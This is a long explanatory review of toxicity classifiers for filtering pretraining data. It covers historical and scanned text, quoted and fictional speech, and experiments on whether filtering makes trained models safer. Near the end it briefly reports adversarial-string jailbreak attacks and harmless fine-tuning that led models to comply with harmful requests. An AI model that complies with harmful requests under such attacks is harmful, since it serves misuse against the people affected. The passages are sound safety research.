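A separate threshold for each group can equalise false positive rates, but raising a group's threshold also means catching fewer of its toxic texts. In the invented example with two dialects, the second threshold flags 5% of harmless texts in A and 12.6% in B. Raising it by half a standard deviation for B alone brings both rates to 5%, but the share of toxic texts caught in B falls from 80% to 64%. Speakers of B would have less protection from abuse in their own dialect. If toxic texts in B also scored half a standard deviation higher than those in A, the share caught would fall from 91% to 80%, the same as in A. A developer therefore needs labelled examples of both toxic and harmless texts in each dialect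 before choosing thresholds.

Such a threshold also requires the developer to know which dialect a document is in, and the detector that Deas and colleagues used is too unreliable on web pages to determine this. Software identifies languages far more easily than dialects, so separate thresholds for each language are more practical. *Apertus* removes the highest-scoring 5% in each language. This corrects for scores that run high or low throughout a language, as Perspective's did in German. It can't fix a poor ranking, so in Arabic, where Qwen3Guard ranks sentences only slightly better than chance, any threshold would remove many harmless texts or miss many hateful ones.

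## Errors on historical and scanned text

A newspaper from 1850 differs from a web comment in style and in what its words mean, and scanning introduces spelling errors. Each difference can mislead a classifier trained on web comments, and each needs its own remedy. Arnett and colleagues built Celadon because they found that existing classifiers did badly on such text, but they print only four passages as evidence.

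### Four passages from the top of the ranking

They ran an open model called roberta_toxicity_classifier on a sample of Common Corpus, looked at the texts with the highest scores, and printed four that they considered harmless.

| Passage | Score | Possible triggers |
|---|---|---|
| A drunken man cuts his own throat with a razor, then his mother's | 0.99 | Real violence and a quoted death threat |
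| Newspaper items on railway discipline, baking powder and the census | Not given | "Fear, hate and strike"; "army" |
| Food laws from the Bible | 0.99 | Archaic wording |
| Inscriptions on French church bells | 0.97 | Capital letters, broken accents, French |

The developers describe the razor passage as literary and don't want to lose literature because it describes violence. But the passage reads more like a news report of a real attack, and Celadon's violence category includes overly graphic description, so a high score is not an obvious mistake. The scores for the other three passages are clearer errors. The second passage mentions the standing army only to say that the census takers outnumber it.

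Arnett and colleagues suspect that archaic language caused the Bible's score. Changed word meanings may have contributed. One verse forbids the reader to "seethe a kid in his mother's milk", which means to boil a young goat, but in modern comments "kid" usually means a child. Three features of the bell inscriptions could explain their scores. Nobody rescored the inscriptions in lower case or with the accents repaired, so the cause is uncertain.

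The developers also chose the passages from the top of the ranking, where a classifier's false positives are easiest to find, and they give no error rate. The examples show that such errors happen, but not that they are common.

### Words that have changed

Word lists also catch harmless uses of the words on them. In one collection of old newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of "bitch", all referring to a female dog or another animal. C4's rule of deleting any page with a listed word would have removed every page where they appeared.

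Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, started with 21,263 entries from existing lists of abusive words and kept 19 that have both a neutral and a derogatory sense and whose use has shifted over time, including "swine", "scab", "mongrel" and "snowflake". "Swine" occurs 37,265 times in their archive of American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and 237 times in their modern collection of online posts. The archive contains far more text, so these counts don't show that the word has become rarer. A filter that treated "swine" as an insult could flag many farm reports in the archive.

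A language model can use the surrounding sentence, which should help it tell whether "pig" means the animal or an insult. But Franzese and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that these models tend to treat today's slurs as if they had always been derogatory. To reduce this bias, they first showed a model only the dictionary definitions and hid the word itself. They then asked two versions of Google's Gemini 3 to judge the remaining 522 words, once as an early 20th-century linguist and once as a modern one. When they repeated this, the same model's lists of shifted words overlapped by only about 20% on average. Llama, which labelled Celadon's training data, is smaller and older than Gemini 3, but its task was easier in one respect because it saw whole passages.

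All 19 words changed from neutral to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, since newspaper editors rarely printed open abuse. Other sources contain insults that modern readers don't recognise. Hoeken, Spliethoff and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Detecting Lexical Change of Hate Speech in Historical Data*, studied 16th-century English religious pamphlets in which Protestants called monks "shavelings" and called Catholics "popelings". They also found that "foxes" became more common as a term of hatred over the century. The web comments used to train a classifier probably don't include "shaveling", and they give it no basis for treating "foxes" as an insult.

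To address this, they used a language model trained on text from 1450 to 1950. They paired ten hateful words with neutral counterparts, such as "shavelings" with "monks", and averaged the differences between the model's representations of the words in each pair. This gave them a direction representing hatefulness, which they used to rank other words. A historian checked the top 25 words for each of two periods and confirmed 22 to 24 in each list as hateful. The check didn't measure how many hateful words ranked lower, but it suggests that a model trained on text from the right period needs few examples to identify hateful words.

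Many ordinary words have also changed their associations. *Chronoberg* (Hegde, Paul and colleagues, 2025) estimates how pleasant words were in English books from five 50-year periods, on a scale from −1 to 1. "Asylum", once mainly a place of refuge, fell from 0.27 in the earliest period to −0.65 in the latest, and "germs", which could mean seeds, fell from 0.15 to −0.61. In total, 7,885 words went from positive to negative and 8,787 from negative to positive. The individual scores are rough because they come from the modern ratings of each word's 20 nearest neighbours. For example, "bewitchments" implausibly rose from −0.20 to 1.00, the top of the scale.

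### Archaic style

Old grammar and conventions can cause software to misclassify text even when every word is familiar. Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents*, used keywords to sort the people in Caribbean newspapers by gender. Many of those labelled as women were ships, because writers called ships "she".

The biblical passage is the main published example of such an error in toxicity classification, and newer models may have less trouble with historical text. In *Prompting Across Time*, Hoeken, Spliethoff and colleagues tested language models on insults in Early Modern English, the language of Shakespeare's time. The models did better on these than on a modern hate-speech benchmark, apparently because the historical examples had clearer labels. This supports Arnett and colleagues' decision to use a language model as annotator.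 It is weaker evidence that language models can identify milder prejudice, which is harder to label in text from any period.

### Scanning errors

OCR software can garble an offensive word or turn a harmless word into an offensive one. Until about 1800, printers used a long form of the letter *s* that the software often reads as *f*, so "sucks" in a sentence about an infant may become "fucks". Longer words are more likely to contain a misread letter, just as longer documents are more likely to contain a sentence that is wrongly flagged.

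*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) reports a character error rate of 0.68% in a hand-corrected sample of Polish print from 1800 to 1918. At that rate, if errors are independent, about 4% of six-letter words would contain an error, and a word list would miss most of those words. This figure covers only legible text, and 45% of the sampled passages were too damaged to correct. At an error rate of 5%, about 26% of six-letter words would contain an error.

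Borenstein and colleagues tested word embeddings, not toxicity classifiers, though Arnett and colleagues cite them as having shown that OCR errors make toxicity classification less accurate. Word embeddings represent each word by a fixed list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. Borenstein's team trained embeddings on the Caribbean newspapers and checked, for 110 common misspellings, whether the correct word was among each misspelling's five nearest neighbours.

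The best embeddings trained on whole words found the correct word for 64% of the misspellings. For embeddings trained on word fragments, the figure was only 37% to 41%, although the fragment vocabulary contained more of the misspellings. The fragment embeddings were more stable, meaning that repeated training produced more similar neighbours. Celadon also splits unfamiliar words into fragments, so it may have trouble recognising a damaged slur, but unlike these embeddings, its encoder takes the rest of the sentence into account.

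Other evidence is also indirect. The survey *Named Entity Recognition and Classification on Historical Documents* (2021) cites a study in which OCR noise consistently affected all six language-processing tasks tested. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) found that a language model trained on conventional OCR text learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning rules raised this to about 70%. OCR noise probably affects toxicity classifiers too, but none of these studies measured by how much.

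Newer OCR systems transcribe better but carry a new risk, because they use language models to guess at damaged words. In *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) describe such a system correctly restoring a barely legible advertisement for storage rooms, but they warn that the same mechanism can introduce errors. Levine and colleagues found that these systems inserted modern facts into old text. A fluent mistake is worse for a toxicity label than an obvious one, because neither a classifier nor a human reader will notice it. In the razor passage, the text says the mother "pressed" her son "up to his violent course", which makes her sound like an accomplice, but the rest of the sentence suggests that she had given up on him.

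### Prejudice without insults

A classifier trained on web comments can also miss politely expressed prejudice. A colonial handbook might, for example, praise "the patient work of guiding a childlike people who cannot yet govern themselves". This belongs at level 3 under Celadon's definitions because it promotes the superiority of one group over another. But it contains no insult, threat or swear word, and it is unlikely to meet Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which is language likely to drive someone out of an online discussion.

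In the nearest direct test, *Responsible AI and the Middle Ages* applied the multilingual version of Detoxify to 2,605 sentences of the *Chanson de Roland*, a medieval epic about Charlemagne's war against Muslims in Spain. The model flagged some explicit threats and insults but consistently missed the false portrayal of Islam, the forced conversions and the racism against Black people. The text was a modern French translation, so neither medieval spelling nor scanning errors can explain these misses. A more likely explanation is that the comments used to train Detoxify seldom present hostility as a story of righteous conquest.

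Very harmful text can use pleasant words. Borenstein and colleagues used a list of words rated for pleasantness to compare how the Caribbean newspapers described different groups of people, and the descriptions of non-white women scored as the most pleasant. They suspect this comes from advertisements selling these women or hiring out their labour, since sellers had a reason to call them agreeable. The finding is based on only 1,548 of the roughly 600,000 people mentioned, but the explanation is plausible. A filter that looks for hostile wording would let such advertisements through.

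The problem also affects modern text. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of modern news and found that Perspective missed a considerable share of what people considered uncivil, including sarcasm. Professional prose of any period differs from the online arguments on which Perspective was trained. Old books also express beliefs that few people now state so openly. PleIAs gave this as a reason for building Celadon, noting that most classifiers weren't trained to detect the kinds of bias common in past centuries.

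### Models trained only on old text

Some developers deliberately keep the prejudice in historical text. They train "vintage" language models only on text from before a chosen date, for example to study how people once wrote or whether a model can predict later events. Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Kocur trained smaller Polish models on text up to 1918.

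All three projects filter mainly for damaged text and for material from after the cutoff date. None describes a toxicity filter among its main steps, and they handle offensive content with warnings instead. Levine and colleagues say that talkie reflects the values of its sources and can offend users, and Kocur says that the Polish models produce antisemitic statements. Luo and colleagues discard fragments with a high proportion of capitals or symbols. This rule would probably have removed the bell inscriptions before any classifier could mislabel them, but it also removes legible headlines and inscriptions.

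*Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a dataset from Harvard Library's collections, keeps its text in the original form and includes a notice about harmful language on its documentation page. The dataset supplied 97.7% of TypewriterLM's training text and part of talkie's, so the decision to keep the original text affects both models. Developers who download the dataset can read the notice, but it isn't in the text the models train on.

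### The norms of the period or of today

Judging a text by the norms of its own time appeals to historians, who want to know what contemporaries found insulting. People in the past had their own scales of severity. Hoeken and colleagues quote a passage from John Foxe's *Actes and Monuments* (1563) in which being called a tyrant is worse than being called foolish. A modern rater might well rate both as mild, and would miss the force of "papist" altogether.

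But "the norms of the period" usually means the norms of those who could publish. Borenstein and colleagues point out that European colonisers wrote most of the Caribbean newspapers, and that only a few wealthy people, mostly white men, could afford to advertise in them. The people for sale in those advertisements surely found them offensive. A filter based on what editors of the time accepted would pass the most widespread prejudice.

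Present-day norms make more sense for a chatbot, because its users live in the present. A model can repeat a Victorian theory of race in a calm, authoritative tone, which some readers will find harder to recognise as toxic than a slur. But removing such texts also removes evidence of what people believed and how they justified it. A vintage model without the racism of 1913 would give historians a false picture of that year, and a general model might have less information about the ideas it is supposed to reject. Rewriting the texts makes this loss harder to notice, because the altered text still looks like a historical source. *Responsible AI and the Middle Ages* calls for an approach "without either sanitizing history or amplifying historical harm", which is a reasonable aim but is not specific enough to use as a labelling rule.

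Developers can resolve part of the dispute by separating what a text means from whether it is acceptable to train on. Whatever the corpus is for, an annotator needs to know what the words meant when the text was written. Whether to train on the text then depends on who will use the model. The same label could lead one developer to exclude a pamphlet from a chatbot's training data and another to keep it for a vintage model. Annotators need a date for each text, but an approximate one is enough. When Hegde and colleagues checked 100 books, the dates in the best catalogue were off by about three years on average, which matters little for meanings that shift over decades.

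### How far Celadon solves the problem

Celadon's written severity levels don't mention any period, but its developers wanted to catch biases that were once acceptable, so the levels in effect reflect present-day norms. The labels also come from a present-day model. Celadon should still handle old style and scanning errors better than a web classifier does, because it was trained on old texts with some OCR errors left in, including many harmless texts with "thou", capitals and broken words. However, Arnett and colleagues don't report Celadon's scores for their four passages or compare it with the older classifier on human-labelled texts.

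Celadon was trained on Llama's labels, so its ability to detect old word meanings and politely worded prejudice depends on Llama's. The labelling prompt emphasized implicit bias, which is an advantage over training on rude comments. But if Llama failed to flag a 17th-century insult or an argument for empire, Celadon learned to miss it too. Humans graded too few passages to show how often this happened.

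Some of the missing tests would be easy to run. Cargnelutti and colleagues have published two machine transcriptions of each of 83.1 million newspaper items, one from conventional OCR and one from a newer system. A developer could isolate the effect of transcription by running Celadon on both versions of a few thousand items and counting how often the level changes. To test for errors caused by changes in word meaning, Franzese and colleagues suggest running moderation systems on harmless uses of their 19 words. Measuring missed prejudice would take more work, because historians would have to read passages that Celadon scored 0, in every language and from every century that a developer plans to filter.

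## Errors on quoted, reported and fictional speech

A filter that accounts for what a hateful word meant in 1850 still has to distinguish an author who uses the word from one who quotes someone else. Philosophers call this the use-mention distinction. "Bananas have a peel" uses a word to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng et al., 2024) applies the distinction to harmful language, which writers usually mention to attribute it to someone or to object to it.

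The invented examples below all contain the same four words.

| Setting | Text | Whose opinion is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | Hill people are lazy, and everyone in town knows it. | The writer's |
| Court ruling | The foreman told the applicant that "hill people are lazy". This was unlawful. | The foreman's |
| News report | The mayor told the meeting that hill people are lazy. | The mayor's |
| Novel | "Hill people are lazy," said the innkeeper, and shut the door. | A character's |
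| Rebuttal | Anyone who thinks hill people are lazy has never seen them bring in a harvest. | The writer's opponents' |

Under Celadon's definitions, the insult belongs at level 2 for race and origin, and the ruling, the report and the rebuttal belong at 0. The novel is harder to grade because the definitions don't cover the opinions of fictional characters. The human annotators gave a race score of 2 to a fictional scene in which a man threatens a Black man, so they apparently counted the character's hostility.

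Mentions can also do harm. The sentence "I'm only repeating what people say, which is that hill people are lazy" spreads the stereotype while disowning it, and Gligorić and colleagues warn that writers can use mentions to disguise their own views. Detecting quotation marks is therefore not enough, and a classifier also has to judge the writer's attitude.

### Why paragraph classifiers confuse use and mention

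Often the classifier never receives the words that show who is speaking. If a judge introduces a witness in one paragraph and quotes the testimony over the next three, a program that scores each paragraph separately will score the testimony as the judge's own words. Truncating long texts causes similar errors. Celadon's sample code keeps only the first 512 tokens, so an essay that quotes a racist speech at length before answering it may lose the answer. A novel may not show that a character is wrong until several chapters later, or at all.

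Even when the attribution is present, a classifier may give it little weight, because offensive words predict toxicity well if few of the training examples quote or condemn abuse. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an extreme case in a public set of 500 comments in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in the Latin alphabet. Placeholders had replaced the offensive expressions, and a rule that flagged every comment with a placeholder found all 125 misogynistic comments with no false positives. A model could therefore get a perfect score on this data without learning anything about quotation.

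### Court rulings

Legal text is a good test because judges and lawyers risk professional sanctions for using slurs but may quote them from the evidence. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022), who compiled *Pile of Law*, a 256-gigabyte collection of legal and administrative documents, ran several toxicity filters on US Supreme Court decisions. The table gives the filters' scores for three sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. ToxiGen is a classifier named after a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech.

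| Case | Content of the sentence | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loving v. Virginia (1967) | Quotes a law that punishes interracial marriage with prison | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Hunter v. Erickson (1969) | Says that the majority needs no protection from discrimination | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Dred Scott v. Sandford (1857) | Denies citizenship to free Black descendants of enslaved people | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

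All four filters gave a higher score to the law quoted in *Loving*, which the court was striking down, than to the passage from *Dred Scott*, which stated the court's own view. A developer who removes whole documents could therefore discard a landmark civil rights ruling while keeping a notoriously racist one.

Henderson and colleagues chose these sentences as illustrations, but they also found that the share of sentences in civil rights cases rated as probably toxic rose sharply between 1950 and 1970, when the court was dismantling legal segregation. They suggest that many of these rulings quoted racist laws before overturning them. This is plausible, but they didn't count the quotations.

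### News and fiction

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 and sorted 928 false positives by probable cause. Counter-speech, which challenges hateful or false claims, made up 6% to 9% of each service's false positives. Descriptive statements, the category closest to news reporting, made up 9% to 35%. These are shares of the errors, not error rates, so they depend on how much of each kind of text the test data contained.

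There is less evidence on fiction. *Lost in Moderation* cites a study in which a GPT model wrote 3,309 synopses of 100 popular American television shows. OpenAI's moderation service flagged a substantial portion of them, and some genres more than others. Synopses have little or no dialogue, so they may be easier to judge than novels. Automated systems can also flag criticism of fiction. Stranisci and colleagues give the example of a review that names a young lesbian and a drag queen as the most compelling characters, and refers to the lesbian with a word that can be a slur. Automated systems flagged the sentence, but the human annotators would have kept it.

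### Rebuttals of hate

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), a set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors, includes 173 sentences that condemn hate by quoting it and 141 that condemn it by referring to it. All of them are harmless, but Perspective flagged 84.4% of the first group and 81.6% of the second.

Perspective's toxicity score flagged only 20% of the replies to hateful statements that Gligorić and colleagues took from human experts. The difference from HateCheck probably comes from how much of the hateful statement is repeated. HateCheck often puts a complete hateful statement inside a short sentence. In Gligorić and colleagues' data, which also included replies to misinformation, the longest run of words that a reply shared with the original statement averaged 3.4 words.

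GPT-4 called 8.9% of the same expert replies hateful. The published rates are all multiples of one ninetieth, which implies that GPT-4 flagged 8 of 90 replies and Perspective flagged 18. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether each text used or mentioned hateful language, it misclassified 20% of the replies as use. Across hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misclassified as use and 4.5% of the others. This suggests that confusing mention with use causes false positives, although some texts may be hard to judge in both tests.

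Quotation marks did not make GPT-4 less likely to flag replies. It flagged 2 of the 7 replies to hate that contained them (28.6%) and 6 of the 83 that did not (7.2%). These counts are too small to show much, but the replies to misinformation had a similar gap (25% against 9.8%). Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the original language is especially harsh.

A better prompt reduced the errors. The researchers defined use and mention, told GPT-4 that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave worked examples and asked it to reason before answering. Its false-positive rate on the replies to hate fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell from 80% to 78%.

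Such a prompt costs too much to run on trillions of tokens, but a developer could use it to label training data for a small classifier. Arnett and colleagues had Llama give each score before its reason, so this kind of reasoning couldn't improve the labels used to train Celadon.

### Tests on newer models

Small language models still do badly on quoted hate speech. In the bachelor's thesis *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on an annotated version of HateCheck, giving each model seven different definitions of hate speech. Depending on the definition, Llama correctly classified between 3% and 34% of the sentences that quote hate and between 13% and 33% of those that refer to it. Qwen's best results on the two groups were 47% and 48%. One sentence the models often misclassified was "You have to stop calling immigrants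 disgusting."

The problem was hard to see in overall accuracy. Under the definition that produced the 3%, Llama was right on 84% of all 3,728 test sentences, because most of them are openly hateful and it recognised those easily. Llama misjudged 105 of the quoting sentences under all seven definitions, so changing the definition couldn't fix those errors.

To test for such failures, Yadav and Bhardwaj wrote pairs of Hinglish sentences that contain the same slur, one labelled misogynistic and the other harmless. They counted a pair as correct only if a model labelled both sentences correctly. A model that flags everything gets half the sentences right but none of the pairs. With the slurs masked, the best of five simple classifiers got 93% of the sentences right but 82% of the pairs.

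A frontier language model labelled all 416 sentences in the full test correctly, but the same model had helped write the test. The labels are also questionable. Yadav and Bhardwaj's main example of misogynistic use is "She was called [slur]", which they pair with the harmless "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong". The first sentence could be a neutral report, which would score 0 under Celadon's definitions. A perfect score therefore shows that the model can recognise condemnation, but court records and news stories often quote abuse without condemning it.

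The gap has narrowed for large models. GPT-4 made fewer than half as many false positives as Perspective on the expert replies, and today's strongest models are far more capable, so they probably do even better. But developers usually run small classifiers over a corpus, and the small language models that might label training data for those classifiers had not caught up in Dragomir's test.

### Whether graded scales solve the problem

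Some grading schemes have correct rules for mentions. Celadon's scale puts objective mentions at level 0, and Mendu and colleagues label neutral discussion of a harmful subject "topical". The models may not follow these rules.

Dragomir's results suggest that explicitly exempting quoted hate speech isn't enough to prevent errors. One of the seven definitions excluded references to hate speech and statements that criticise it, but under this definition Llama still misjudged 78% of the sentences that quote hate, and Qwen misjudged 53%. Chance and Chang similarly argue that, for reclaimed slurs, definitions in a prompt can't replace judgement of context.

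Llama 3.1 8B, which labelled Celadon's training data, is closely related to the model Dragomir tested. It also reacted strongly to any description of violence, so Celadon has probably learned to classify some reports of violence as violent content.

Celadon's test results can't show how often it mistakes neutral mentions for toxic text, because level 0 combines neutral mentions with text unrelated to the subject. If 20 of 1,000 level 0 passages quoted or reported something hateful, a classifier could get all 20 wrong and still be right on 98% of the passages. With a separate "topical" label, researchers can count how often a classifier confuses topical pages with toxic ones. Mendu and colleagues used such a label and found that most of their classifier's false positives for hate and violence were neutral reports.

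A developer could run a similar check on Celadon with a few hundred quotations, news reports and novel scenes from the corpus. People would first have to agree which ones should score 0, and the novel scenes would need an added rule about characters.

### Whether more context helps

More context should help a classifier if it contains the attribution, but it can also hide real toxicity. Henderson and colleagues took the 5,000 sentences from Supreme Court decisions that ToxiGen had scored highest and rescored them with up to two surrounding sentences on each side. The scores fell by 55 to 57 points out of 100. Some of these drops were probably correct, because the added text showed that the court was quoting someone. But Henderson and colleagues also give examples of passages whose scores fell even though they were still clearly toxic.

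Part of the drop may come from selecting the sentences with the highest scores, which have little room to rise, so almost any change to the text would lower them on average. A better test would add the real surrounding sentences to one copy of each passage and unrelated neutral sentences of the same length to another. If both scores fell equally, the classifier would be responding to the amount of harmless text rather than its meaning.

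*Lost in Moderation* found that commercial services did best on the Civil Comments dataset, where comments averaged 48 words, and suggests that the greater length helped. This is weak evidence that context helps, because the datasets also differed in subject, style and how openly they expressed hate. Perspective also had an advantage because its developer, Jigsaw, had used comments from the same source in one of its competitions.

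The language model being trained may also miss the context around a quotation. Henderson and colleagues point out that some models process only 512 tokens at a time. If a hateful quotation in a court ruling fills most of that window, the model learns from it as if it were ordinary speech, even if the judge condemns it on the next page. A developer who trains on short passages therefore has a reason to filter out long quotations that would be acceptable when training on whole rulings.

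### Documents, sentences and tokens

A developer who scores whole documents still has to combine the scores of their parts, so the problem remains. Suppose a court ruling has 200 sentences, one of which quotes a racist law and scores 0.9, while the others score 0.02. A rule based on the highest score would remove the ruling. A rule based on the average, about 0.024, would keep it, but would also keep a pamphlet with 199 mild sentences and one call for violence.

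Removing single sentences, as Dolma's developers did, loses less text but can damage what remains. If the filter deleted the quoted law from *Loving*, the model would be trained on a ruling that strikes down a law but no longer includes the law's wording.

Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered even smaller units in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They wanted models to learn as little medicine as possible while keeping related knowledge such as biology, so they trained a classifier to mark individual medical tokens. In one version, the model could read the marked tokens but was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged the models' knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did.

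The first version would suit quotations well if it were applied to toxicity. A model could read the law quoted in *Loving* and learn from the court's answer without being trained to write the law. After a false positive, the model would miss training on a few dozen words instead of a whole ruling, although it might become worse at quoting the law accurately.

The method may not work as well for toxicity as for medicine. Medical text has a distinctive vocabulary, but the prejudice in the *Dred Scott* sentence comes from the whole statement rather than any one word. The classifier would still have to distinguish use from mention if the developer wanted the model to learn from quotations but not from insults.

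## Whether filtering by toxicity makes the trained model safer

Developers filter a corpus because they expect the model trained on it to behave better. To test this, researchers have to train several models from scratch, changing only the data. This is expensive, so few such tests exist, and most use small models. Some tests measure safety by how often a model writes toxic text, and others by how often it goes along with a harmful request.

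### The 2023 baseline

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each to see how choices about data affect behaviour. For the toxicity tests, they took C4 without its word-list filter and removed every document that scored above a threshold on Perspective. They also tried the Shutterstock word list and an inverse filter that removes the least toxic documents. The table gives the changes relative to a model trained on all the text.

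| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Any with a listed word | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |

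Stricter filtering made the models less toxic. The strictest threshold halved toxic output but removed 39% of the training text. The word list reduced toxicity about as much as a threshold of 0.7 but removed 50% more text.

Perspective both filtered the training text and scored the model's output, so any prejudice it misses could have passed from the corpus into the model and gone undetected in the test. The strictest filter also reduced the score for toxic output proportionally less when the prompt was a toxic sentence opening (from 85 to 55, about a third) than when it was a harmless one (from 42 to 20, about half).

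Filtering made the models worse at recognising toxicity, even after each model had further training on labelled examples. Most of the loss was on difficult cases. The strictest filter lowered the score on one ordinary test set only from 91.2 to 89.4, but lowered the score on the last round of DynaHate, a set of deliberately tricky examples, from 84.2 to 75.6. The inverse filter gave the best detection on every test set, so Longpre and colleagues recommend it for models that will moderate content.

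Longpre and colleagues point out that the losses in question answering may come from having less text to train on. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that removed 54% of C4 raised the average question-answering score by 0.7%. Toxicity filters may also remove good writing, since documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than those with low toxicity scores. Books in particular combined profanity with careful prose. An earlier paper, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), also found a small loss on a test of using context from long passages, where a model trained on filtered text scored 48.5% and its unfiltered counterpart scored 50.1%.

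### Adding toxic text on purpose

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output before any tuning for behaviour, but most people use models that have been tuned. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether some toxic text in pretraining makes the later tuning work better. They trained one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, in shares ranging from 0% to 25%. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so adding 4chan text did not reduce the amount of clean text.

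The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Steering finds a direction in a model's internal numbers that separates toxic from harmless text, and shifts the numbers away from the toxic side while the model writes. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains it to prefer the better of two answers. The table compares the model trained without 4chan text to the one trained with 10%. The models were given prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), and Perspective scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

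| Treatment | ToxiGen: 0% / 10% | RTP: 0% / 10% | Loss: 0% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
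| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan text made the model more toxic, as expected from the 2023 results. After every treatment, the model with 4chan text was less toxic than the one without it, though only slightly so after supervised fine-tuning. With steering, toxicity was lowest when the share of 4chan text was 10%, and it rose again at higher shares.

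Comparing the models at the same steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because steering damaged its language more. At similar losses, the 4chan model is still less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 with medium steering, against 19.8 for the clean model with strong steering) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO results are better evidence that toxic data helps, because the two models' losses are nearly equal and the 4chan model is much less toxic on both tests.

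Li and colleagues explain the effect by how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share space. The entanglement of concept *i* is its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

Each *v* is a direction of length 1, so *E* is 0 if a concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. With *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, the highest entanglement is at least √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)). For the toy model, which has 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, this minimum is 0.43. In that model, a concept that was rare in the training data became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in a filtered corpus, steering a model away from it may therefore also disturb unrelated concepts.

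The evidence for this mechanism in the language models is weaker. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations were, on average, only about one percentage point more accurate at recognising toxic text in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the model trained on clean data.

Two small models per setting are too few to support Li and colleagues' claim that their result definitively answers whether developers should filter out toxic text. The team also tested attacks that search for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. With strong steering, these attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, a gap that could be due to chance. 4chan is an extreme source, so the experiment provides little evidence about the milder prejudice in old books.

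### Filtering compared with rewriting and teaching

Maini and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests instead of toxic output. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters, tuned them to refuse such requests, and then trained them further on school mathematics problems. Earlier researchers had found that this kind of training, though its content is harmless, makes models refuse less often. The table shows how often the models complied afterwards. The scores come from the developers' safety classifier and range from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful).

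| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten text that had scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on text that had scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus "moral education" | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text gave a slightly worse result than not filtering at all. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any. But their filter also removed mildly sensitive text that scored 1 to 3, so the experiment doesn't show that removing only the worst text would do any harm.

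The rewritten text presents harmful material as part of an explanation. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. The conversation's opening mentions neither the city nor the year. The refusals are dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, and the moral education texts are these dialogues rewritten as articles.

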